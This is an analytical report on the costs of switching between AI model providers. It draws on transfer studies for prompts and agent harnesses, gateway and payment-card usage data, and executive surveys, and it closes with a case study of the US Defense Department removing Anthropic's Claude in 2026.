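The premium therefore measures the value of the incumbent's cache. The rival charges newcomers nothing extra, and a customer whose cache had lapsed would save money by moving. Sending the 100,000-token history uncached costs only about 1.5 US cents at the rival's list price, and the customer pays this once, because the rival then caches the text too. However, the rival's discount on cached text is smaller, so at list prices the repeated part of a long conversation would still cost roughly three and a half times as much as with the incumbent. This is an ordinary price difference that would remain however easy it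 was to move.

This would hardly affect the insurer, because each claim is a separate conversation. It could send new claims to the rival while the old provider finished the open ones. The premium matters more to a firm that passes the same long conversation back and forth between providers, since each provider has to process whatever the other added.

Speed was the larger obstacle in this pair. With 200,000 tokens, the incumbent began to answer in 1.5 seconds with a warm cache and 4 seconds with a cold one. The rival took 41 seconds warm and 71 seconds cold, so a warm cache would not have solved the problem. Lu and colleagues tested only these two providers, and price and delay would differ for another pair.

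They also propose a remedy that no provider offers. A customer's history would carry a verified record of its age, and a new provider would charge less for the older parts. For a history built up over ten equal rounds, this would cut the new provider's cold charge by between 4% and 68%, depending on how steeply the discount grows with age.

### Moving prompts

Engineers often tune a prompt by trying many wordings on a set of test cases and keeping the one that scores best. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises several earlier studies which found that the best wording for one model is usually not the best for another, sometimes even within one company's range. If a tuned prompt stops helping when a firm switches models, the firm is left roughly where it would have been with a plain prompt, which may be adequate.

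Recent experiments on moving between AI systems found losses of a few percentage points. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested prompts tuned for four models on four kinds of programming task by swapping them between the models. A model's own tuned prompt raised its score by 3.5 points on average, while another model's prompt raised it by 1.3 points, a little over a third as much. Tuning again for the new model would recover the rest of the benefit. Borrowed prompts helped on two kinds of task and did slight harm on the other two.

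A prompt tuned for one AI model can improve or worsen another model's results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 49 transfers of prompts between models, tested on chess puzzles. Of these, 31 improved the score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite helped its own model the most but made five of the seven other models worse, while a different model's prompt improved all seven. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, though less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and occasionally did worse than the untuned original. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average change of –1.4% for prompts moved between models on a reasoning test.

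In all of these tests, researchers compared scores on tasks with known answers. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a real move at their employer, Verint, whose question-answering system helps call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be withdrawn. Verint has to make such a change roughly every twelve months.

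Verint tested eleven replacement models with the old prompt. Two from OpenAI failed immediately because they could not reliably produce the structured output that the rest of the software required. A third had the same trouble until the engineers added examples to the prompt. Three more did not clearly beat the old model on accuracy, and another was too slow. That left five, all more accurate than the old model.

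Casey and colleagues then tried to adapt the prompt to one of the five, by hand and with two automatic tools. None of the new versions was clearly better across both test sets, and they concluded that the original prompt carried over "surprisingly well". But the old model came out in 2024, so it was easy to beat, and the test sets were small, with 51 of Verint's own questions and 200 public ones. A migration between two current models might show losses that did not show up here.

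Verint's review process limited its choice of models more than the prompts did. Many models never reached the tests because they failed internal checks on privacy, bias and licensing, or would have cost too much to host in the regions where Verint's customers require their data to stay.

### Moving agents

Besides a prompt, an agent needs a harness, which is a program that gives the model tools, carries out its commands, returns the results and decides when to stop. Several groups have used automatic search to improve a harness for one model and then run it unchanged with other models.

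In most of these tests, part of the improvement carried over. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a harness improved for GPT-5.4 on command-line tasks raised that model's success rate by 7.3 points. The same harness also helped on all five alternatives, though GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points at a lower or higher reasoning setting. In *SelfSearch* (2026), which used a standard test of fixing software bugs, harnesses were moved between OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Harnesses developed with one company's model raised the other's success rate from 81.7% to between 83.3% and 85.0% in one direction, and from 75.0% to between 76.7% and 79.2% in the other. In *HarnessNet* (2026), two small models that failed most household tasks in a text-based simulation succeeded on 69% and 50% of them with a harness developed for a third model.

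By contrast, *VERSE* (2026) found that ten harnesses evolved with a small model gave an average benefit close to zero when run on another model. One of the ten did transfer well, and it explains much of the disagreement. It included a tool that let the model edit files without writing shell commands, where a misplaced quotation mark can ruin the whole edit. Many models make that mistake, so the tool helped the new model too. Harnesses that corrected the small model's peculiar habits did not help a model without those habits.

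In the insurer's system, a tool that looks up a policy and returns the result in a tidy format should work with any competent model. An instruction added because the old model kept treating hotel deposits as flights may be useless after a move, or may confuse a new model that never made the error. Engineers who record why they added each instruction will know which ones to delete after a switch.

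Quick tests can mislead a firm about the effect of switching models. In *DynaHarness* (2026), researchers replaced the planning model of a robot agent with Claude Sonnet 5, and the success rate in a pilot fell from 45% to 25%. The drop came from one task, where re-tuning the prompt doubled the new model's success rate. Over 40 further attempts on other tasks, the old model succeeded 75% of the time, while the new one succeeded 80% of the time without re-tuning and 75% with it.

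All of these experiments are limited to improvements found by a computer search over a few hundred benchmark tasks, each with an automatic check of success. The insurer's instructions came from a year of complaints, audits and arguments between departments, and many of its claims have no agreed right answer to check against. If its staff can't measure how well the present system performs, they can't tell how much performance they lost by moving, and that uncertainty may deter them from moving more than the loss itself.

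### Fine-tuned models

The parameters of a fine-tuned model cannot be used in a model with a different design, so a firm that switches providers has to fine-tune again, if the new provider offers fine-tuning. There are few direct measurements of how much quality such a firm loses.

The closest evidence concerns soft prompts, which are strings of numbers that a system learns for each user and feeds to the model in place of written instructions. *Don't Start Over* (2026) treats these as incompatible with a new model, particularly when the two models represent words with lists of numbers of different lengths. Its solution is to train a converter that turns each user's old string into one for the new model, without changing the new model or the old strings. This takes less computation than learning every user's preferences again, but it requires the old strings, some records of user behaviour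 and access to the inside of the new model. A customer of a closed service may have none of these. The teacher's notes, by contrast, are in English, which every assistant can read.

### What shared standards cover

Connections to other software used to be among the hardest things to move, because engineers wrote each one for a particular AI product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, has made them easier to move. It puts a small program, called a server, in front of a database or an application. When an AI system connects, the server sends it a list of the available tools, describing each one and the inputs it needs. The model chooses a tool, the AI system passes the request to the server, and the server returns the result in a standard form. A firm with six internal systems and two AI products could need twelve connectors without a standard, but with MCP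 it needs six servers, which both products can use.

*Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) now belongs to the Linux Foundation and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all support it. The paper describes MCP's scope as transport and discovery, meaning how a system reaches a service and finds out what it offers. MCP does not specify what the information means once it arrives, so two models can receive the same stored memory, such as "the deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off", and draw different conclusions about whether the deadline has moved. Vadnere and Lonarkar rewrote 176 invented memories in a more explicit form to test whether three families of model would then agree more often. They found no significant improvement on facts, and a small improvement on emotional tone that was no longer significant after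 statistical correction.

A model connected to the right database through MCP can still pick the wrong tool, or enter the date of the claim where the date of travel belongs. A new supplier still needs a security review, even if it supports MCP. The built-in memories of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude remain separate and have no common format.

Requests to the models have also become similar. A request generally contains the model's name, the messages so far, descriptions of any tools, and some settings. Many providers accept the format that OpenAI popularized, so a program written for one can often call another after a developer changes the web address, access key and model name.

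A model gateway hides the remaining differences between providers. The firm's software sends every request to the gateway in one format. The gateway converts it to the chosen provider's format, forwards it, and converts the answer back. If that provider is down, the gateway can send the request to another, usually without any change to the firm's code. Growth at one gateway, OpenRouter, suggests that firms have adopted the idea quickly. Its weekly traffic rose from 0.4 trillion to 27 trillion tokens between December 2024 and March 2026, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

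A gateway gives a firm access to a second model, but the firm's work may still fit only the first. The two OpenAI models that failed Verint's format test would have failed it through a gateway too. Providers can't use each other's caches, so a firm can end up paying the uncached price repeatedly if its gateway sends each request in a long conversation to whichever provider is cheapest at that moment. Price lists are harder to compare when one provider counts 1.38 tokens for every token another counts in the same text. The gateway is also another supplier, with its own keys, logs and outages, and a firm that sends everything through it depends on that one company for access to all its models.

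The shared formats depend partly on companies that could gain by abandoning them. Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) described AI services as fairly open, with downloadable conversation histories and common protocols, but thought it inevitable that some companies would try to keep users by taking control of their personal data.

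## What firms and users do, and what managers say

Transfer tests measure what a customer could move. To find out whether customers do move, economists have studied records from gateways, cloud companies and payment cards, and some firms that sell AI tools have surveyed managers. The records show customers adopting new models within weeks, but many surveyed managers describe changing provider as hard. Much of the disagreement arises because the records and surveys cover different customers, and because a customer can adopt a new model without leaving its old provider.

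### Turnover among the leading models

Using public usage figures from the gateway OpenRouter, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the leading model usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of traffic that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them was on the market in February. Among providers, Anthropic had half of all traffic early in the year, Google passed 40% by the summer, and xAI took a large share from late August with a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

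OpenRouter was growing so fast that companies' shares could change a great deal without any customers leaving, so changes in share don't by themselves show that customers switch freely. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, counted 3.2 trillion tokens in a week of August 2025 and 9.9 trillion in a week of the following February. If every customer had kept every existing task where it was, those tasks would still have shrunk to about a third of the traffic, and a company that began with a 60% share and won no new work would have ended with about 20%.

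Demirer and colleagues also looked at the twenty days on either side of several big launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed, so most of these customers were upgrading from one Anthropic model to another. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced Claude 3.7 in the same way, though many customers kept using the older model. Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI subsidised heavily and the coding app Roo Code offered free, won a very large share within a week. Its main rivals stayed on their earlier trends, and Demirer and colleagues concluded that it had enlarged the market. Their before-and-after comparisons could mislead if something else happened in the same weeks, such as a large new app joining OpenRouter.

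Some customers switch providers completely. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight and much cheaper. The same paper puts the closed models of the four leading American laboratories at 23% of OpenRouter traffic by July 2026, compared with about 75% for closed models from all makers in December 2025. The American companies' traffic was still growing in absolute terms, so the fall in share came at least partly from new work going elsewhere.

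### Whether several models means several providers

Demirer and colleagues also had records of each firm's daily use of models on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. Over that period, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50%. Most firms with several models still relied on one for over 90% of their use, although a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues think most were experimenting.

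The 50% may overstate the share of firms with a second provider ready, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in that period. A firm that sent hard questions to a large OpenAI model and easy ones to a small one would count as using several models, but an OpenAI outage could still stop all its work. The figure could also be too low, because the Azure data leave out whatever a firm bought elsewhere. If the travel insurer used OpenAI through Azure and Claude through Amazon, it would appear as a firm with one provider. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, which draws on OpenRouter, and its abstract does not mention firms that use several models.

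Payment records are better for this purpose because they identify the company being paid. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses, publishes a monthly index of the share of its customers that pay each AI provider. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) reported the figures for the turn of the year, and The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reported those for April.

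| Share of businesses on Ramp paying | December 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 19.5% | 34.4% |
| OpenAI | 36.8% | 35.9% | 32.3% |

Between January and April, Anthropic gained about fifteen points and OpenAI lost fewer than four. On these figures, firms that dropped OpenAI could account for only about a quarter of Anthropic's gain, though OpenAI may have lost more firms and replaced some of them with new customers. Most firms that took up Anthropic were therefore either new to AI or adding a second provider.

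In January, 16% of businesses paid both companies, up from 8% a year earlier. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, saw two possible explanations. Engineers might prefer one company's model and the sales team the other's, in which case firms would keep paying for both. Or firms might be trying Anthropic before choosing one company, in which case the overlap would shrink. So far it has grown, from about 41% of the businesses that used either company in January to 52% by the summer, according to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026).

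Ramp's data support the claim that firms can easily start paying a second provider, which is narrower than Ramp's description of AI as a category with "low lock-in and minimal switching costs". As The Decoder points out, the index records which companies a firm pays but not how much it uses them. If the insurer bought Claude subscriptions for five engineers and left its claims system where it was, the index would count it the same way as a firm that had moved half its operations to Claude.

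### Why gateway users are the easiest customers to move

Gateways make it easy to change models, and firms choose them partly because they expect to switch. OpenRouter's records therefore come from customers who were already unusually willing to switch when they signed up. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly app developers, disproportionately young firms and startups. Programming makes up nearly half of recent traffic, and role-play about 15%. A firm with a claims department and a long security review is more likely to buy from a cloud company or directly from the model's maker. Turnover on OpenRouter is therefore closer to an upper limit on how readily firms switch than to an average.

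Data from Ramp's customers, who are more ordinary businesses, give some support for this. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that demand for cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the share of firms paying OpenAI or Anthropic. On OpenRouter, the American companies' share of traffic had fallen steeply. Both can be true because OpenRouter's figures count tokens and Ramp's count firms. A few very heavy users can shift much of the traffic while tens of thousands of businesses do not change what they use.

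Even gateway users don't always switch to save money. Many companies host the same open-weight model at different prices, so a customer can change host and keep the model. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that raised its price by 10% lost about 11% of its traffic for that model. If customers cared only about price and had no switching costs, the host would have lost nearly all of it. Some customers may have stayed for speed or reliability, and OpenRouter's software picks the host for many requests. But inattention probably also kept some customers from switching, and technical standards can't fix that.

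Lisk, in a student thesis at New York University, estimated where customers go when they respond to a price change. He sorted each company's models into price tiers and compared weekly use from August 2025 to February 2026. When one product's price rose by 10%, use of a typical rival in the same group (open or closed models) rose by about 1.3%, while use of a rival in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about fifteen times stronger within the groups than between them, with a plausible range of ten to forty-nine times.

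In Lisk's estimate, developers who leave a closed model tend to choose another closed model, although an open one may cost a tenth as much. The estimate also counts moves within a single provider, such as from Google's most expensive tier to its cheapest. Lisk had to assume the size of the whole market, which he set at twice OpenRouter's traffic. His data end in February 2026, before the American companies' share fell to 23%, and developers may now switch between closed and open models more readily.

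### Users who stay with old models

Despite this turnover, some customers stay with a model for a long time. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. Three of the five authors work at OpenRouter and the other two at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They grouped users by when they first used a model and tracked how many were still using it later. For some models, an early group stayed far longer than later groups. The researchers call this the Cinderella "Glass Slipper" effect. They argue that the model happened to fit what these users needed, so the users had no reason to look further.

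Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found older model versions in use alongside newer ones. They work on AI Ping, a service that routes requests to companies hosting open-weight models, and used its records for the last three months of 2025. DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models received 32% of the requests to the models compared, and the newer V3.2 received about 25%. Qwen2.5-72B remained in use after Alibaba released its successors.

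Li and colleagues suggest that customers stay with an older model because it is a safe choice once it has passed a firm's tests and staff have tuned their prompts and controlled the costs, even when a nominally better model comes out. But they warn that their data, which cover one quarter, cannot establish this. To show inertia, they would have needed to follow the same customers through a release and see who moved and when. Some customers may have been halfway through upgrading in December, and others may have had easy work that the old model did well.

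The customers in this study could keep using the old version as long as some company hosted it. The maker of a closed model decides when to withdraw it, and every customer then has to switch.

### Why staying does not prove lock-in

A hundred firms might renew with provider X every year because each prefers X and would choose it again if it were starting from nothing. They might also renew because each thinks provider Y would be worth £20,000 more to it, but moving would cost £50,000. The renewal records would be identical, although the firms are locked in only in the second case. Renewal records alone therefore can't distinguish state dependence, the effect of past use itself, from a lasting preference for the product.

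Both groups keep renewing, so following the firms for longer won't tell them apart. Economists look instead for an event that changes what customers use without changing what they like. Suppose X fails for several months, and all the firms pay to set up Y. When X comes back, the first hundred firms return to it if they like it enough to pay for a second move. The second hundred stay with Y, because they preferred it all along and have now paid the switching cost that kept them away.

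A temporary discount can also show whether past use influences choice. Some programmers used Grok Code Fast 1 because it was free. If they had kept using it at a full price they would not have paid before, their past use would have been influencing their choice. No published study seems to have followed them.

When a bank replaces an expired card, subscribers have to decide whether to renew, whereas in other months the payments go through automatically. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2024) studied ten subscription services and found much higher cancellation rates in the months when cards were replaced. A new card doesn't change how much someone likes a service, so some subscribers must have been paying out of inattention. The same test would work for AI subscriptions, and the card data for it already exist.

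Inattention is a form of state dependence, but it creates only weak dependence on a provider. Usage records show that a customer stayed, but they don't distinguish a subscriber who has forgotten a monthly payment and could leave in five minutes from a firm that might need months to leave because its tests and prompts fit one model.

Prices also make it hard to separate switching costs from other reasons for staying with a provider. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* quotes an estimate that moving work to cheaper open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to AI users worldwide. The paper infers that customers are paying for reliability, for integration and to avoid the cost of migrating. The cost of migrating is a switching cost, and so is integration if the firm would have to rebuild it, but reliability is a benefit the firm gets for the extra money.

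Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 about why they stay with an assistant. People whose main assistant was Claude gave the highest ratings for how well it matched their needs, 4.0 out of 5, and the lowest for habit as a reason, 3.3, which is still above the middle of the scale. Claude had 7% of these users overall but 33% of the coding tasks, which suggests that many people choose an assistant for what it does well. Zou leaves open how much of the switching depends on habit and how much on the task. Self-reports couldn't settle this, because people are poor judges of their own inertia.

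One participant interviewed in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) had both motives. This person checked facts by moving between several assistants, but discussed hobbies only with Gemini, which already had information about their passion for birds. They thought getting Claude to the same point would take "a whole day" and was "just too annoying". Their switching cost was negligible for fact-checking, but about a day's work for conversations about birds. That is a small cost, but it still seemed larger than any likely benefit of switching to Claude.

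### The consumers who moved to Claude

In early 2026, around the time the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, consumers signed up for it in unusual numbers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* reported an analysis of card payments by about 28 million Americans, which found record numbers of paying Claude subscribers by late March. The analysis left out businesses and people who use Claude free. It counted people who joined Claude, some of whom will have kept ChatGPT as well.

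A small survey on switching AI assistants in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covered 237 people. Fourteen had made Claude their main assistant, eleven of whom had come from ChatGPT. ChatGPT was by far the most widely used assistant in the sample, so most people who switched to any rival would probably have come from it. Claude users who also used many other models tended to be less satisfied with Claude, which may mean that they were still looking for something better.

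No published study seems to have followed the people who switched in early 2026, so it is uncertain how long the change lasted. In June, Zou found that Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. About a third had used Claude in the previous month, so far more people used it as a secondary assistant than as their main one.

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how long subscribers stay, using card records covering 174 million American consumers. In April 2026 about 2.9% of them paid for at least one of the main AI services, nearly all on plans costing $30 a month or less. The Chinese news outlet IT之家 gives the paper's figures by provider in *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). Of people who began paying OpenAI, 77% were still paying a month later and about 45% after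 a year. After a year, xAI had kept about 33%, Anthropic 30% and Google 25%, while Netflix and Spotify keep nearly 70%.

People who joined Claude in March 2026 had been subscribers for less than a year when the paper came out in October. If they behave like earlier subscribers, roughly seven in ten will have stopped paying by March 2027. They may be more loyal, since people who move for reasons of principle are not typical subscribers, or less loyal if those reasons fade.

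Egan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are low. Besides low retention, they found that in the month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the rate at which people came over from a rival or renewed rose by about 25%, according to IT之家. Customers were also very sensitive to price, and the paper's model implies that a provider that raised its price by 10% would lose 46% of its paying users. If many of her provider's other customers are this sensitive to price, the history teacher has little to fear from price increases.

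However, people who stop paying may not have left. If the teacher cancelled her subscription, she could probably keep using the free version of the same assistant, with her conversations and notes still in it, whereas a Netflix customer who cancels stops watching. Card records do not show whether someone who stops paying has moved to a rival's free service, stayed on the same provider's, or given up AI altogether. The low retention rates therefore understate how many people keep using the same assistant. Cancelling a payment is also much easier than rebuilding a year of notes elsewhere.

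By contrast, CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC Bank found little turnover among households that pay for AI, with subscriptions "getting stickier". But PNC's data cover only part of the country's spending, and a service can keep a larger share of its customers each year and still lose most of them. Egan and colleagues' much larger sample deserves more weight.

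The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business summarises a study of app downloads for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Big launches coincided with growth in the whole category and did little visible harm to rivals, and people often added an assistant without removing one. This pattern fits neither mass switching nor a captive market. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly used different ones for different tasks. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several at once had become less common as each service became able to do more. That makes switching easier to consider, because any one service is enough, but it also leaves more people with all their history in one place.

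Egan and colleagues also found that consumers cared much less about which provider they used than about having AI at all. If this holds, what a provider can charge will depend more on the cost of switching than on whether users would give up AI. The finding is about preferences, though, and does not show whether people could manage without AI.

Providers may yet make it harder to leave. In January 2026 Google began connecting Gemini to users' Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. Lisa (2026) suggests in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that such integration may decide which companies keep their customers. Most of the card records are from before these connections became common.

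### What managers say

Zapier, which sells software for connecting apps and AI models, commissioned the most detailed survey about changing AI vendor. It covered 542 American executives and decision-makers whose organisations already paid for AI, and took place between 30 January and 6 February 2026. Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, reports the results on Zapier's website:

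- 89% thought that they could switch to another AI vendor within four weeks. This includes 41% who expected it to take two to five working days and 13% who expected to finish in one day.
- 66% had already tried to move between AI platforms.
- Of those who had tried, 42% described the move as smooth. The other 58% said that it had failed outright or taken significantly more effort than expected.

Flanigan calls the first answer "delusional optimism" and the last one reality. The numbers don't quite support the contrast. About 38% of the executives had been through a failed or unexpectedly hard migration, and only 11% doubted that they could switch within a month. So at least 27% had been through such a migration and still thought they could switch that quickly. They may be deluding themselves, but a firm that expected a move to take two days and needed two weeks would give the same answers,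 as would one that had learned from its first attempt how to manage a second.

The 58% is also hard to interpret because it combines moves that failed with moves that succeeded after extra work, and the published results do not separate the two. If nearly all of these moves failed, many firms are stuck, but if nearly all succeeded, most firms that tried to change vendor managed to do so. The term "AI platforms" is broad too, and could cover a claims system or a meeting transcription tool.

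Zapier profits if firms worry about switching costs. Nearly every part of Flanigan's article ends by recommending Zapier's product as a way to change models without rebuilding everything else. This interest affects which questions the survey asked and which numbers reached the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. Zapier's press release led with a "wide gap" between expectation and experience, while a model provider might have led with the 89%.

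In a gloomier report from IBM, 71% of 1,000 executives called switching difficult. IBM has a commercial interest in that result because it sells software for running models from several makers, and consulting to install it. The answer "difficult" is also weak evidence of lock-in. The insurer would call moving its claims system difficult, although it could afford to do it, and a manager can agree both that switching is difficult and that it would take less than a month.

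No statistical office or university seems to have asked firms what happened when they changed AI provider. The closest to an outside view comes from the economic consultants Charles River Associates, whose *Contested ground early competition and market dynamics in generative AI* draws on a survey of business leaders and reports that firms use several providers at once. That agrees with Ramp's payment records, and with the 44% in Zapier's survey who said they used several vendors to spread the risk. These findings don't show how hard it is to move a task that already depends on one provider. A useful survey would ask firms, for one named system at a time, how long the move took, what it cost, and whether they went back.

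Zapier also asked executives what would happen if their main AI vendor's services ended tomorrow. 47% said at least one key business function would stop working properly, and another 27% said they relied on their vendors for most or all of their operations. Only 6% said they could stop without any interruption. Zapier's press release uses these answers as evidence that most firms cannot walk away, but the question was about a sudden loss of service, not a planned move.

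At least 63% of respondents must have said both that losing the vendor tomorrow would disrupt the business and that they could replace it within four weeks. The two answers are compatible because the disruption could occur while the firm is replacing the vendor.

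## Organisations that had to stop using an AI model

Executives in Zapier's survey were imagining the loss of a vendor, but a few organisations have had to stop using a model. The fullest record comes from the US Department of Defense, which took a little over seven months in 2026 to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems. Officials and contractors predicted at the outset how long the job would take, so their forecasts can be compared with the result.

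### How far the Pentagon relied on Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth $200 million each. But when its dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis in February 2026, Claude was the only leading model on its classified networks.

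A defence official said in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which makes up the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. So some of the dependence on Claude came from an earlier choice of cloud supplier, a small example of the path dependence that Arthur modelled. Many staff also thought Claude was better than the alternatives.

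Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has suggested using such models to condense more intelligence than human analysts could and to predict what might happen in a conflict. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that militaries use to analyse intelligence and target weapons. Air Force Times reported in March that some of Maven's prompts and automated workflows came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Pentagon programmers also used widely for other software.

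Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software and couldn't launch a weapon. That probably made it easier to remove than the travel insurer's agent, which pays claims itself.

The department's leaders did not know how much they depended on Anthropic's products. Defense One reported that they were asking military commands to describe how they used the products, and they later ordered contractors to do the same. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael called the discovery that they might have no alternative a "whoa moment for the whole leadership". Firms that say they could change vendor within four weeks may not have checked how much they use their current vendor's products either.

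### The order of 27 February

The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, barred military contractors from doing business with it, and gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The formal notice followed in the first week of March.

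Hold-up usually involves a supplier demanding more money. Here the Pentagon objected to a supplier's conditions of use, and Michael said he feared the model might stop working in the middle of a mission. The Pentagon's leaders preferred to leave, but they hardly weighed the switching costs, since they were still finding out who used Claude. The order forced the analysts, programmers and contractors who relied on it to stop using it.

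### What staff had to rebuild

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Adapting everything around the model was slower. Operators would have to change the data they fed in and work out again how to share results with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. They would then have to check that each new model behaved as they expected. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, and programmers who moved to new tools would lose the agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data.

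Any replacement also needed security approval, which Kahn described as "excruciating" even for ordinary software. Installing Microsoft Office, she said, takes months.

Staff who had used Claude for months lost, among other things, the benefit of knowing which prompts worked badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The most skilled users had the most to lose because they had built the most elaborate workflows. Transfer tests miss this switching cost because they measure how well a prompt works with a new model but don't measure how well people work with it.

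In the first weeks, staff took back some searches of large datasets from Claude and did them in Excel, an official told Air Force Times. This is the only clear report of withdrawal in the episode.

### Staff who waited

Many of the people who had to carry out the order thought it was a mistake. One contractor said that IT staff "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some were "slow-rolling" the change, and others were getting ready to go back to Claude when the dispute ended. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay because they expected a settlement before the six months were up. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to another provider and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

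Dixit's model predicts this behaviour. Anyone who rebuilt a workflow in April would have wasted the effort if the government had settled its dispute with Anthropic in June. But waiting also made the eventual move larger. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were delaying because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, which somebody would later have to replace. The hypothetical retailer had the same problem, because its switching cost rose by $10,000 a month.

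A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September, according to Reuters (2026). In October, a bipartisan group of former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop.

### Forecasts and outcome

Just before the order, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that it could take three months or longer to get an equally powerful model onto the classified networks, and 12 months or longer to replace what Claude did. In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products used for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's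 *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI signed a deal to put its models on classified networks. But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (cited in 정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

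| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three months or longer to get an equally powerful model onto classified networks | People familiar with the dispute, February | Tests of possible replacements were still going on in June |
| Six months to hand over to another provider | Hegseth, February | Use ended after a little over seven months |
| Twelve months or longer to replace what Claude did | People familiar with the dispute, February | About 90% had moved after six and a half months |
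| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement for an existing system | Saunders, March | Use ended after a little over seven months |

Removal took less time than the longest forecasts predicted, but about five weeks more than the official deadline allowed. 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Some parts of the military set their own deadlines. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, which TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) describes as earlier than the Pentagon's deadline.

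Saunders was probably wrong partly because he was talking about replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The Pentagon also approves software for its own networks, so it could prioritise the reviews itself. Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked". A bank or an insurer that wanted to leave as quickly could speed up its own checks but not its regulator's.

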